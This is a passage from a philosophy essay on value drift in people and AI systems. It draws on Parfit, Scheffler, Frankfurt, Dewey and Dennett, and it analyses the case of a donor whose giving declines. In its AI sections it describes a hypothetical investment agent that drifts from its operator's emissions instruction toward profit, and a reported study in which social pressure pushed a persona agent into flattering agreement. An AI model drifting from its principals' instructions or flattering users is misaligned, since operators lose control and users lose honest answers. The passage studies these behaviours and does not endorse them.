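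If moral values were simply what makes someone the person they are, the direction of the change shouldn't matter. A cruel man who becomes kind has lost as much of his old character as a kind man who becomes cruel. So the experiments seem to have measured something besides identity, probably in part a belief that people are good underneath. When the donor cuts her giving, a fellow effective altruist may think she has lost her true self, while her mother may think she has found it.

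The phrase "the same person" is also ambiguous. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that psychologists had confused being similar with being the same individual, which Hofweber distinguishes as qualitative and numerical sameness. A man who says his wife isn't the woman he married means that she has changed, not that she is a different individual. Later experiments by Melissa Finlay and Starmans, in *Not the Same Same* (2022), support the objection. When asked about the two kinds of sameness separately, people could judge that someone had changed a great deal morally and was still the same individual.

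The experiments are therefore good evidence that people treat moral values as central to character, but weak evidence that they think a person stops existing when those values are lost. The relatives of the dementia patients still took the person they were asked about to be their mother or husband.

### How much of her has to last

Some people do hold the stronger view, at least about themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit a large estate. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but fears his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think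 he has ceased to exist.

If we take the nobleman literally, his ideals can't drift, and at some point a conservative landowner replaces him. But then he has a poor reason to restrict what the landowner does, because it is unclear why he should decide what happens to property that someone else will own. The donor's savings fund is different, since she earns the money before she changes. But a pledge to give away a tenth of her salary for life would bind the woman of thirty-five, and if the donor believed that woman was someone else, she could hardly promise on her behalf.

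Parfit's account of persons avoids this all-or-nothing choice. He thinks a person's survival consists largely in psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. Two stages of a life are *connected* to the extent that such connections hold directly between them, so connectedness comes in degrees. They are *continuous* if a chain of strongly connected stages joins them. Parfit counts connectedness as strong if the number of direct connections from one day to the next is at least half the number in the life of nearly every actual person.

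A person's concerns can be continuous from year to year and still change completely. To simplify, suppose someone has ten concerns and each year replaces one of the original ten with a new one. She keeps nine of her ten concerns from each year to the next, but only five of the originals remain after five years, and none after ten. Someone who replaced all ten overnight would change just as much, but without that continuity.

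This is roughly the contrast people want between drift and replacement, and it doesn't require any value to be an essence. It also suggests that even the overnight change needn't be the end of a person. She would still have her memories, her Spanish, her fear of dogs and her half-finished plans for the garden, and on Parfit's view these links count too. Values are some of the connections that hold a life together, and probably important ones, but there are others. The donor at thirty-five remembers signing up to give her tenth and feels awkward when friends mention it, as few people would about a stranger's broken resolution.

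Parfit accepts that someone still has to decide how many links are enough, but he thinks this matters little. Once we know how strongly the woman of thirty-five is connected to the woman of twenty-five, and in which respects, there may be no further fact about whether she is "really" the same person. This seems good enough for ordinary human drift. A human being also has one body and one continuous history, so in practice nobody has trouble finding the donor to ask about her values.

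### What drifts when an AI system drifts

AI systems lack this convenience. Suppose the investment agent described at the beginning, which is instructed to favour firms that cut their emissions, now trades mainly for profit. At least four things might have changed its values.

One candidate for the bearer is the set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to text. In most systems the weights stay the same while the model is in use. If the weights are the bearer, then the bearer did not change while the trades went wrong. The same weights produced green trades when given one text and profitable trades when given a longer one, just as a person with a steady character behaves differently at a funeral and at a party.

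Another is the single conversation or run, which begins with the instruction and grows as the agent adds its own trades, notes and results. The run does change, and its earlier parts influence later ones, so it is a causal series like the donor's gifts. But it may last only an afternoon. If the operator starts a fresh run with the same instruction and the agent buys green again, the drift was confined to the old run.

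An agent with long-term memory falls between the two. In the scenario that Westover and Khandelwal describe, the memory changes how the agent tends to behave, so the natural bearer is the weights and the memory together. Their scenario also shows how easily people can fix something other than what went wrong. When very long chats bring out strange personality traits, the developers respond by fine-tuning the model (training it further). This changes the weights, so it affects every later conversation that uses them, including those in which nothing had gone wrong.

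A developer may also train a model to present a particular character, with a name, a manner and a set of commitments. One character can appear in thousands of conversations at once, and a later model with different weights can take it over, as a new actor takes over the part of Hamlet. But as a candidate for what persists, the character has the same problem as an essence. If it is a certain set of commitments, it can't lose them, and only a system that plays the character can move away from it.

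Finally, a company may release a series of models under one name. Each version may be a separate set of weights that never changes after release, yet customers may find the fifth more cautious than the first. The series has then changed as the Manchester moths did, through the replacement of its members. Unlike a human donor, a model can also be copied. An engineer can train one copy to prefer profit and leave the other alone. Both are continuous with the original, so it would be arbitrary to say that the original has or hasn't drifted, and more sensible to say that one branch changed and the other didn't.

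The choice of bearer can depend on the purpose. An operator deciding whether to restart the agent should ask about the run, and a regulator comparing this year's product with last year's should ask about the series. But a claim that "the AI's values have drifted" is incomplete until the speaker says which of these things is supposed to have lasted through the change.

### An agent that stops being itself

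Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, defines drift in a way that seems to bring back the idea of an essence: "An AI agent drifts when it stops being itself." He says he means this literally. The agent he studied, Ada, runs on one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, whose weights he did not change. A document called the Card makes Ada distinctive. It is about 4,200 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and software inserts it into every session, together with relevant memories. The Card contains a sentence stating who Ada is, eleven values, a description of her voice and six sample answers from earlier sessions.

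Tanner thinks that a model gives generic answers by default, that the Card keeps Ada's answers away from these, and that drift is their return toward the generic as the Card's influence weakens. To measure it, he put fixed questions to the model many times, with and without the Card, and compared how the answers began. The questions included a challenge to prove that Ada has any persistent identity and a request for an update on her research. He calculated the distance between two sets of answers as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reflects how well someone could guess which set an answer came from. The distance is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and about 0.83 if they have nothing in common.

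The Card made a difference. In 200 replies to the request for an update, Ada began in 55 different ways, counting the first ten tokens, while the model without the Card always began the same way. The two conditions shared no openings, so the distance between them was at its maximum. For the challenge to her identity, the distance was only 0.28. Tanner attributes this to the model's earlier training, which had already given it a firm way of answering questions about its own identity that the Card could shift only so far.

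The evidence that Ada *drifted* is much weaker. Tanner first filled her context, the text a model reads before answering, with up to 280,000 tokens of bureaucratic prose. The variety of her openings to the research update, measured as entropy, fell by about half. He also treated three of the questions as the corners of a triangle, with the distances between Ada's answers as its sides. He then calculated the triangle's magnitude, which is roughly the effective number of distinct points. For three points at equal distances *d*, the magnitude is 3/(1 + 2e^(−d)), which is 1 if they coincide and approaches 3 as they move apart. The magnitude of Ada's triangle fell from 1.604 to about 1.588, while the model without the Card didn't change.

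But the prose was a single repeated passage. When Tanner used varied prose, the triangle kept its full size up to 150,000 tokens, and he now attributes the shrinkage to the repetition. He hasn't repeated the test of Ada's openings with varied prose. The triangle's stability also doesn't show that Ada stayed in character, because the triangle was just as large without the Card. It can stay at full size as long as answers to three different questions begin differently, whoever is answering.

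A preliminary test with social pressure produced a larger effect. After ten turns of conversation designed to push Ada into flattering agreement, her answers were 0.62 from her usual ones, or three-quarters of the maximum distance, and reinserting the Card did not change the figure. Tanner had no control condition to show whether a different reminder would have worked better. All these results come from one agent, which also contributed to the research, and Tanner himself gave her answers full marks for quality at every context length. He also measured how answers open, which is closer to voice than to values, so Ada could start every reply in her usual way and still have stopped caring about honesty.

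Tanner's definition has a more basic problem. If Ada literally stops being herself, she no longer exists, so there is nobody left who has drifted. His description of the agent in the early stages as "recognizably itself but fainter" doesn't fit this literal reading, because faintness comes in degrees, like Parfit's connections, and numerical identity does not. Tanner measures changes in how closely a running system resembles the character in the Card, and the system persists through those changes.

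The Card does not work like a hidden inner nature either. In the picture that Sober criticised, an individual has a natural state, and outside interference pushes it away from that state. In Tanner's picture, by contrast, the generic model is the natural state, and Ada's identity is the interference, which somebody has to maintain from outside. If the system has a nature to which it returns when left alone, the generic model is that nature.

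The Card is more accurately called a specification, like the recipe a restaurant expects its cooks to follow. The soup can gradually drift from the recipe, and it is useful to measure how far. The recipe itself can't drift, though the owner can rewrite it. If Tanner replaced one of Ada's eleven values tomorrow and she followed the new Card perfectly, she would have changed relative to the old Card but would be entirely herself relative to the new one.

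## What valuing could be, if not possession of an essence

At twenty-five, the donor sends a tenth of her salary to the malaria charity on the first of every month. On a Tuesday in mid-June, she sends nothing and doesn't think about malaria all day. She has lunch with a colleague who has never cared about charity. Most people would still say that on that Tuesday she values the lives of distant children and her colleague doesn't. On another such Tuesday ten years later, most people would say she values those lives less than she did at twenty-five.

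Nobody gives anything on any of these days, so the difference can't be in what people give. If the donor has no generous core, something else must be true of her on the first Tuesday but not of her colleague, and it must have weakened by the later Tuesday.

### A thermostat on a mild day

Worley's account seems to fail this test. If valuing is only the event of a brain sensing that something is good, the donor doesn't value any distant child on that Tuesday, and people who are asleep value nothing. Worley accepts something close to this when he calls valuing a momentary act that has no room to change.

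But Worley's own comparison with control systems supplies what is missing. A thermostat set to nineteen degrees keeps that setting on a mild evening, when the room is too warm for it to switch the heating on. If a child turns the dial down a little every week through the summer, the setting changes even though the heating never comes on. In Worley's version, the brain senses something as good when it brings the system closer to a set point. Both the set point and the habit that this signal strengthens outlast the moment.

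This answers the claim that valuing is momentary. Acts of valuing end, but the disposition to perform them remains in between, as a mother goes on loving her son while she fills in her tax return. On the Tuesday in June, the donor would be upset if a friend told her about a malaria outbreak and would want to do something, whereas her colleague would change the subject. By the later Tuesday, the donor's reaction would be milder. The investment agent likewise keeps its dispositions at the weekend, when the markets are shut and it makes no trades.

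An account of valuing that includes only acts has trouble explaining even those acts. Suppose the colleague once put ten pounds into a malaria collection because his manager was holding the bucket. His brain may have sensed that this was good, but whether the good thing was a child's recovery or his manager's approval depends partly on whether he would have given if nobody had been looking, which is a fact about his dispositions. So even a single moment of valuing has a definite object only because of how the person would respond at other moments.

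Worley's emphasis on habit is harder to defend. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), the psychologist David Neal and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they liked it much less. The habit had survived without the good sensation that is supposed to sustain it. Similarly, if the donor stopped caring about the charity but never got round to cancelling her monthly payments, her pattern of giving would continue. Worley defines value drift as change in habits, so he would have to say that her values hadn't drifted.

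### Belief, feeling and reasons

Samuel Scheffler's account includes more of what people ordinarily mean by valuing. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, a pair of lectures, calls valuing a complex syndrome of attitudes and dispositions. He is careful about the noun: as he told 3:AM in an interview, he has not tried to say what value is, only what it is for someone to value something. He first set out the account in his essay "Valuing" (2010), where it has four conditions. Applied to the donor, they are:

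- She believes that saving distant children is good or worthwhile.
- She is open to various emotions about it, such as relief when deaths fall and distress when they rise.
- She experiences these emotions as fitting, and isn't embarrassed by them.
- When she decides what to do with her money, she tends to treat the children's needs as reasons.

All four can be true of her even while she watches a film. The colleague may meet only the first. He might agree, if asked, that saving children from malaria is excellent, and then do nothing about it.

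The distinction between valuing something and believing it valuable is one of the most useful parts of the account. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, points out that a person can in principle judge any number of things valuable, but has the time and emotion to value far fewer. The donor at thirty-five still speaks warmly of the charity and may believe in its work as firmly as ever, so she need not be a hypocrite. But news of an outbreak no longer upsets her much, and she rarely thinks of the charity when she plans her spending. She has moved partway from valuing the children's lives to merely believing them valuable.

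Scheffler uses a thought experiment to describe the separate ways in which something can lose importance. Suppose you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death. A cancer researcher who knew this might well lose heart, since a cure may be decades away and would help people only briefly even if she found it tomorrow. Her reasons for doing the research might seem weaker, her emotional investment might fade, and she might come to doubt that the research was worthwhile at all. One piece of news accounts for all three changes, whereas the donor's emotions and reasons could fade over ten years without any news, and her belief that giving is worthwhile could stay the same.

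Kubala thinks the belief isn't even necessary. He imagines Rafael, who considers professional sport a waste of time and money. Rafael is living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in it. He learns about the German players, watches matches in pubs, and is disappointed when Germany loses the final. He thinks his disappointment fits the occasion. He still says no when asked whether following football is a worthy pursuit.

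One might object that Rafael values the excitement of the tournament, not football. Kubala suggests that if he is still following matches in the autumn, he probably does value football. One might also insist that he must have an unspoken belief that football is good, but the only evidence for this belief would be his emotions and choices, so it would add nothing to the explanation. Kubala's reply seems right, and it means that people can acquire a value against their own considered opinion. Someone who checked for drift by regularly asking herself what was worthwhile would miss this kind of change.

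### What lies under the dispositions

Scheffler's list leaves open how much of the syndrome a person can lose and still count as valuing something. It also leaves open whether the dispositions *are* the valuing or only its symptoms. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, show that the second question can matter a great deal. On what they call the surface-account, valuing something means having enough of the characteristic dispositions, strongly enough. On the layer-account, it means having a mental state that represents the thing as valuable. This state normally causes the dispositions but can exist without them.

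Their example is Barak, who used to be a devoted partner to Abby. He worked through their quarrels, shared her joys and disappointments, and took her needs seriously when he made decisions. Then his job wore him down, he lost touch with his friends and his health got worse. Now he is severely depressed. He forgets what Abby needs, barely reacts to her news and has no energy to settle an argument. Yet he sincerely says that he values their relationship. On the surface-account, he no longer does. A defender of the layer-account can take his statement as evidence that the underlying state has survived.

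The two accounts would therefore describe Barak's recovery differently, if he recovered. On the surface-account, he lost a value and regained it, while on the layer-account he may have valued the relationship throughout, and only the expression of that value changed. Someone who prefers dispositions can also say that he may have valued it throughout. A glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when it falls, because the foam masks its fragility. Depression might mask Barak's devotion in the same way. Jahn and Beck prefer to distinguish two dispositions, one to respond to Abby's needs and another to respond to them when not depressed. Barak has lost the first, which they think is the one that matters for valuing.

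They don't choose between their two accounts, and suggest that the choice depends partly on what someone wants to use the concept for. Psychologists who want to explain behaviour have reason to look for an underlying state. The surface-account has an advantage for people who have to live with Barak, or who want an honest answer about themselves, because under it nobody can settle the matter by saying that deep down he still cares.

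The donor at thirty-five might make that same announcement. On the layer-account, it would be weak evidence that she hasn't drifted. It is weak for Kubala's reason, which is that her sincere words show only that she *believes* the children's lives are valuable, and her colleague believes that too. To defend her, a layer theorist would need to say what further state she is in and how anyone could detect it. This is easy for Omohundro's machine, because the stored utility function is the layer. For a human being, the theorist is largely relying on psychology to find such a state in the future.

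Shard theory is an attempt to keep that promise. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in *The shard theory of human values* (2022), hoping that understanding how people form values would help researchers shape the values of AI systems. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like those in which it earlier led to reward. For example, when a toddler tastes juice, her brain strengthens whatever made her reach for it. Next time, the sight of the carton is enough to make her reach. As she learns more about the world, the same influence can make her walk to the kitchen to look for a carton she can't see. An adult has many shards, and what she does depends on which of them her situation activates and how strongly each one influences her.

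On this theory, the donor can value distant children without permanently representing them as valuable. One influence on her may have formed when friends praised her first gifts, and another when she read about a particular child. On the Tuesday in June neither is active, but both are still stored in the connections of her brain. They can weaken, new ones can outweigh them, or the contexts that trigger them can become rare. If she moves to a town where nobody talks about giving, they may never become active. If her concern then returned at full strength during a weekend with her old friends, that would show the influences had survived and had only lacked a trigger.

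Nobody has isolated a shard in a human brain, and the theory rests on contestable assumptions about how the brain learns, but it has some support from a much simpler system. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and several colleagues studied an artificial neural network that had learned to find a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. They found eleven internal channels that tracked the position of the cheese, and by altering these they could partly redirect the network. So at least one trained system contains separate, context-dependent influences on its choices that researchers can find and change, though it is far simpler than a person who gives to charity.

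### Caring takes time

Worley's moments of valuing might also fail for the simpler reason that some kinds of valuing can't happen in a moment. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished caring about something from merely wanting it. As Rousse explains in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, the difference is partly one of time, because a desire has "no inherent persistence". A craving for ice cream that lasts from four o'clock to five is still a real craving. But if a man said he had cared about refugees from four to five, we would conclude that he had merely felt sorry for them or was showing off.

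Persistence alone isn't enough, since a smoker may want a cigarette every day for years and wish that he didn't. For Frankfurt, people who care about something are also committed to their own desire for it. A review of *The Reasons of Love* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that people typically want some of their desires to persist, and are indifferent or opposed to the persistence of others. At twenty-five, the donor wants to help distant children, and she also wants to go on wanting to help them. On the Tuesday in June, she would be dismayed to learn that she would lose interest by Christmas. This is also why she might consider putting her savings into a donor-advised fund.

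A person's desire and her commitment to keeping it can change separately. By thirty the donor is giving about 6%. Suppose she still wants to give each month, but would shrug if someone predicted that she would soon stop wanting to. She still has the desire but is no longer committed to keeping it. For Frankfurt that would be a serious change, though it would not show in her bank statements. Someone who feels her concern slipping away and hates it is in the opposite position, because she is losing the desire but is still committed to keeping it.

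Frankfurt may ask for too much reflection, however. Scheffler observes that there is something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to be preserved. But the donor wants to preserve the children, which is different from wanting to preserve her own concern for them. If a foundation promised to pay for every bed net from now on, she could happily let her concern lapse. Many people also care about their dogs without having any views about which of their own desires should last. Frankfurt's defenders could say that such people's commitment shows in how they would react if they felt themselves ceasing to care. That is plausible for some of them, but it is still easier to believe that commitment to one's own concern often accompanies caring than that caring consists in it.

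### Tools from earlier problems

Frankfurt's donor wants her desire to last, but the American philosopher John Dewey would have asked whether it should. Van de Poel and Kudina explain in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022) that Dewey divided valuation into two stages. Prizing is an immediate, almost instinctive reaction, such as the pang the donor feels when she sees a photograph of a sick child. Appraisal is asking whether the thing deserves that reaction. In Dewey's words, "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability".

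Prizing on its own is very close to Worley's momentary act, and Dewey thought there was little to say about it beyond that immediate values occur and people enjoy them. But he also described general ideas of value that people take from one situation to the next and test there, much as scientists test hypotheses. Van de Poel and Kudina build their account on these general ideas. They define values as evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences and that people in a society share to some extent. These devices help people notice what is at stake in a situation, judge it and see what they might do about it. On the Tuesday when the donor gives nothing, she still has her value, just as she would still have a tool that she knew how to use but wasn't using that day.

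Value change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. They try out their existing values on it, and sometimes this changes the values. Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three results.

In **value dynamism**, people reinterpret a value for one situation only. For example, Jane is very hungry, and she and her brother Bob have four slices of bread between them. At first she wants all four, but she holds back because that would conflict with her idea of justice. After some thought, she concludes that justice here means sharing according to need, and takes three. If she goes back to equal shares at the next meal, her general value hasn't changed.

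In **value adaptation**, the new interpretation carries over to other situations. The internet developed around the hope of remembering everything forever. Then people began to suffer for it, as when a teacher lost a job over an old photograph showing bottles of alcohol. After many such cases and a 2014 European Court of Justice decision, Europeans had a "right to be forgotten", which lets them demand the removal of some material about themselves.

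In **value emergence**, existing values are not much help, so people develop a new one. Van de Poel and Kudina's example is sustainability. German foresters were using the term by 1713 for replanting woods, but it became a widely shared standard only in the late twentieth century, after pesticides, nuclear accidents and other disasters had weakened people's belief in continuous progress.

Van de Poel and Kudina admit that the boundaries between these kinds of value change are not sharp. A British law of 1974 already allowed some old criminal convictions to be disregarded, so one could argue that the right to be forgotten only restored an old balance under new conditions, which would make it dynamism. One could also call it a new value, because it seems opposed to the original hope of perfect memory. Van de Poel and Kudina also mention changes of weight, in which people keep the same values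 but rank them differently. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety seem to have become more important relative to privacy and economic welfare, and this shift partly reversed later.

Dewey also rejected the sharp line between final and instrumental values on which Yudkowsky's story of the Dexters and Sinisters depends. He thought every end is provisional, and nobody can tell whether an end is desirable without considering what it takes to achieve it. If that is right, the donor who discovers what her giving costs her family may properly revise her end, not just her means. Her value would have changed because she learned something, and the change would be neither a mistake nor an accident.

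But the donor never conducted an inquiry of this kind. Van de Poel and Kudina are mainly interested in whole societies, and they treat inquiry as a reflective process, so their account doesn't obviously cover her, though it can be stretched to. In the year she moves house, she decides that being generous means giving 9%, just for now. The next year she starts from 9% and makes another exception. Each decision looks like dynamism, a sensible reading of her value for the circumstances, but each becomes the starting point for the next. After ten years "generous" means 2%. She has adapted the value without ever deciding to, which fairly exactly describes what many people seem to mean by drift.

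### Patterns and squirgles

The accounts so far look for the donor's value in her brain, her dispositions or the ideas she shares with others. Daniel Dennett instead considered when an observer is justified in attributing beliefs and desires to something. He thought we are justified if doing so lets us predict what it will do, whether it is a person or a chess computer. As long as the investment agent keeps acting as if it wants lower emissions, an operator can predict its trades by attributing that desire to it, without knowing anything about its weights.

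In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that values can be more than a convenient fiction. He proposed that a pattern really exists in some data if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item. To simplify, suppose the donor makes 120 monthly gifts over ten years, giving a tenth of her salary for the first five years and a fiftieth for the next five. Describing this with the single rule "she gives a tenth" takes sixty-one items, because the rule needs sixty exceptions. Two rules and the date of the change take only three. If she instead gives a tenth throughout, except for one December when she forgets, one rule and one exception describe her giving completely. Saying that she adopted a new value in December and dropped it in January would lengthen the description unnecessarily.

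The count is crude, but it makes the difference between a change and a lapse clear. It also accounts for the Tuesday in June, because a rule about the first of the month predicts that the donor will give nothing on the fifteenth. She still has the value on that day, in the way that a car has a speed at noon. Cars have a speed at each moment and can slow down, even though speed only makes sense over a stretch of road.

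Prediction doesn't always pick out one pattern. Perhaps the donor has always given away whatever was left after paying for a comfortable home, and comfortable homes became more expensive when she had children. This unchanging rule might predict her gifts as well as the two rules with a date. Dennett accepted that two quite different attributions could do equally well, and that there might then be no deeper fact about which is correct. People who are sure that either the donor's values changed or they didn't will find this hard to accept.

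Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, use a similar idea to explain how people can learn about their *own* values. They imagine a computer-generated video of a strange object, a "squirgle", that doesn't exist outside the screen. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle when it comes back, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there, and discover a scratch she hadn't noticed. The squirgle counts as a thing because what appears on the screen is consistent over time and can therefore be described compactly. Readers can likewise be right or wrong about the colour of Harry Potter's eyes, although he doesn't exist. For values, the brain's reward signals take the place of the screen. The donor feels satisfaction at one thing and none at another, and gradually works out what she values, as if there were a definite object behind the feelings.

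The comparison helps distinguish learning about one's values from changing them, which the other accounts tend to blur. If the squirgle turns round and the viewer sees a scratch on its back, she has learned something about it. If a scratch appears on the front, which was smooth a minute ago, the squirgle has changed. Similarly, suppose that at thirty the donor is moved by a film about battery hens. If she had never given hens a thought, she may have discovered something that was true of her all along. If she had seen several such films at twenty-five and felt nothing, it is more natural to say that her values have changed. A reader of the post suggested a test much like the count of rules above, in which values have changed to the extent that one set of values doesn't summarise the reward signals better than two.

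Another reader argued that Wentworth and Lorell had misidentified what is fictional. In this reader's view, the brain is real and treats reward as a clue to where more reward lies, while the conscious self is the fictional character, a story the brain makes up because it helps with complicated matters such as cooperation. But if the story helps, it must affect what the brain does next. That makes it a strange sort of fiction, unlike the squirgle, since a viewer's beliefs about the squirgle can't change what appears on the screen.

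### When the map changes the land

In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes this effect central to a proposal about where values come from. He suggests that people's early behaviour has many unconnected sources, including inborn drives. To understand themselves, people interpret this behaviour as if it served a coherent aim. The aim is fictitious at first, because nothing in them was pursuing it, but they then adopt it and start to pursue it.

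The donor might have made her first gift to sponsor a friend who was running a marathon, her second out of guilt after an expensive holiday, and her third because an appeal happened to arrive on payday. Looking back, she concludes that she is the kind of person who helps the world's poorest people. This doesn't explain the first three gifts, but it does explain the fourth, because believing it leads her to read about charities, pick the one with the bed nets and promise a tenth of her salary.

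Worley held that values, as things, are inferences drawn after the fact, and so they result from change and don't cause it. Benson-Tilsen can accept that values are inferred after the fact but deny that this prevents them from causing later changes. A value might start as a reification and become a cause, as a border can. Unlike Worley's drawings of continents, some maps change the land. When diplomats draw a border across an empty plain, the line at first corresponds to nothing. Then governments put up fences and customs posts, and twenty years later the people on either side speak with different accents.

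Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser found something similar on a small scale in *Compliance without pressure* (1966). They asked Californian householders to let someone put up a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the small favour had led people to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. Later studies have generally found much weaker effects, and the experiment didn't directly measure how people saw themselves. Nor does it show that most human values begin this way. But it makes one step of Benson-Tilsen's story believable, that people who have done something become readier to do more of it.

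The same process could also run in reverse. The donor loses her bank card while moving house and misses a few payments. When she notices, she decides that she must not be as generous as she thought, which makes it easier to give less the next year. An accidental lapse would then have become a change in what she values, because of how she interpreted it. Or she may go on thinking of herself as generous but stop acting that way, as she seems to have done at thirty-five, when she still speaks warmly about the charity.

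Each of these accounts gives the donor something to have on the day when she gives nothing, and none of them needs an essence. They locate the change in different places:

| What valuing is | What can differ between two times | What would count as drift |
|---|---|---|
| A signal in a control system that strengthens habits | The set point and the strength of the habit | The same kind of act gradually feels less good, and the habit weakens |
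| A cluster of belief, emotions and dispositions to see reasons | Any part of the cluster | Much of the cluster fades, even if the belief remains |
| A mental state beneath the dispositions | The underlying state | The state itself fades or gives way to another; a change in behaviour is only evidence of this |
| Learned influences that certain contexts trigger | The strength of each influence and what triggers it | The same context comes to produce different decisions, because other influences have grown stronger |
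| Caring | A lasting desire and the person's commitment to it | The desire fades, or the person stops minding whether it lasts |
| Using evaluative devices from earlier experience | The meaning and weight of a value, or the stock of values | Readings meant for one occasion carry over and add up to a new general meaning |
| A real pattern in conduct | The rule that best predicts what the person does | Two rules with a date between them do better than one rule with exceptions |
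| Something inferred from feelings of reward, like the squirgle | What the feelings seem to reveal | A part that the person already knew well now looks different |
| An interpretation of oneself that one has adopted | The interpretation, and how far the person lives by it | The interpretation gradually alters or loses its hold on what the person does |

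## Telling changed values from changed beliefs and circumstances

If a value shows in how someone responds to things, any change in response can look like a change of value. A San Francisco Bay Area resident told Worley that they had grown less troubled by inequality. They saw extreme wealth beside extreme poverty so often that they found it hard to feel the frustration they once had. They had got used to it rather than thought it over and revised their beliefs, and "value drift" seemed to them a good name for what had happened.

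Worley took the resident's worry as evidence that only the conditions had changed, because he thought the resident wouldn't be worried if their values had really changed. In reply, the resident asked whether they would still value the welfare of distant people as much if they stopped giving to charities that help those people, even if they felt that they valued it. At the very least, they said, they could no longer tell what they valued as easily, because the emotional signal had gone.

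The worry is weaker evidence than Worley suggests. On Frankfurt's account, someone can lose a desire while still being committed to having it, and would then have good reason to worry. Worley's rule would also mean that nobody could notice their own values changing and mind it.

A more informative test is whether the resident's frustration would return if they spent a year in a town with fairly equal incomes and then came back. If it did, they had adjusted to the Bay Area much as eyes adjust to a dark room. If they still felt as little when they walked past the tents, something more lasting had changed. It also matters whether they would still vote for a tax to pay for housing, because people learn what they value partly from their feelings, and those feelings can change while the values stay the same.

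### One switch, two explanations

Suppose that each year the donor can either send a gift abroad or give the same sum to a local food bank. She values a successful gift abroad at 1, a failed one at 0, and the local gift, which is certain to do some good, at 0.4. At twenty-five she thinks the foreign charity works with probability 0.8. The expected value of giving abroad is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is twice the value of giving locally, so she gives abroad.

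By thirty-five she gives to the food bank. Perhaps she has read that most of the nets go unused, and now puts the probability that the charity works at 0.2. Or perhaps her estimate is still 0.8, but the local gift is now worth 0.9 to her. Her bank statements look the same either way. Then a friend shows her a careful new study, which convinces her that the probability is 0.85.

| What changed by thirty-five | Giving abroad, before the study | Giving abroad, after the study | Giving locally | What she does after the study |
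|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the charity | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.4 | Gives abroad again |
| Her valuing of the local gift | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | Still gives locally |

A study can distinguish the two explanations only if they predict different donations. Evidence that raised the friend's probability to 0.95 would send her money abroad on both explanations, and evidence that raised it only to 0.3 would leave it at the food bank on both. She gives abroad whenever the probability is higher than the value she puts on the local gift, so her values set the point at which she would switch, and her beliefs determine which side of it she is on. If that point has risen from 0.4 to 0.9, her values have changed, even if she has been so confident in the foreign charity that she never stopped giving to it. A commenter on LessWrong proposed a similar distinction between changes in someone's beliefs about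 facts and changes in the values that a given set of beliefs would lead them to.

Beliefs and values can change at the same time. Suppose the probability falls to 0.5 and the value of the local gift rises to 0.6. Neither change alone would have moved her money, since 0.5 is more than 0.4 and 0.8 is more than 0.6, but together they do, since 0.5 is less than 0.6. It would then be a mistake to attribute the switch to her beliefs alone or her values alone.

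A commenter on the EA Forum concluded from an example that nobody could tell changed values from changed beliefs by observing behaviour. In the example, April and Autumn are billionaires who pay for bed nets. Both think that research on aligning AI has a 0.01% chance of success, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, so the research is worth a million lives in expectation. Later, both value the research at a billion lives and fund it. April has changed her beliefs and now thinks the chance of success is 10%. Autumn has changed her values and now counts success as equal to saving 10 trillion lives.

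That is true of their grants, but they would probably differ elsewhere. April should accept a bet at fifteen to one that the research will succeed, and Autumn, who still thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, should refuse it. Even this isn't decisive, because we can infer someone's beliefs from a bet only if money would be worth as much to her whether the research succeeded or failed. If April expected successful research to make everyone rich, she might refuse the bet because she would have little use for the winnings.

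Sometimes neither beliefs nor values have changed. If the donor takes a large pay cut to work for the malaria charity, she may give it less money while caring about its work as much as ever. If she planned from the start to give most of her money early, because she thought the best opportunities would come then, she is still acting on her old values when she gives less at thirty-five.

### Whether deeper values always stay fixed

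One could go further and claim that people's deeper values never change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("There is no disputing about tastes", 1977), the economists Stigler and Becker came close to this. They proposed treating tastes as things that "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Their reason was largely methodological. An economist who says the donor gives less because her tastes changed has stopped looking for an explanation, and could say the same about any behaviour. An economist who assumes her tastes stayed the same has to look for a change in prices, income or something else measurable.

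Stigler and Becker argue that even an acquired taste for music, which seems like an obvious change in values, need not be one. On their account, the listener wants musical appreciation all along, and listening builds skill at getting it. An hour of Bach gives more appreciation to a practised listener than to a beginner, so the practised listener spends more hours listening.

The method works well where someone can check the proposed cause independently. If mortgage payments explain why the donor gives only 2%, she should give more once she has paid off the mortgage. If she buys a boat instead, the explanation fails. A defender of fixed values could still say that she always wanted enjoyment and has only now learned how much she enjoys boats.

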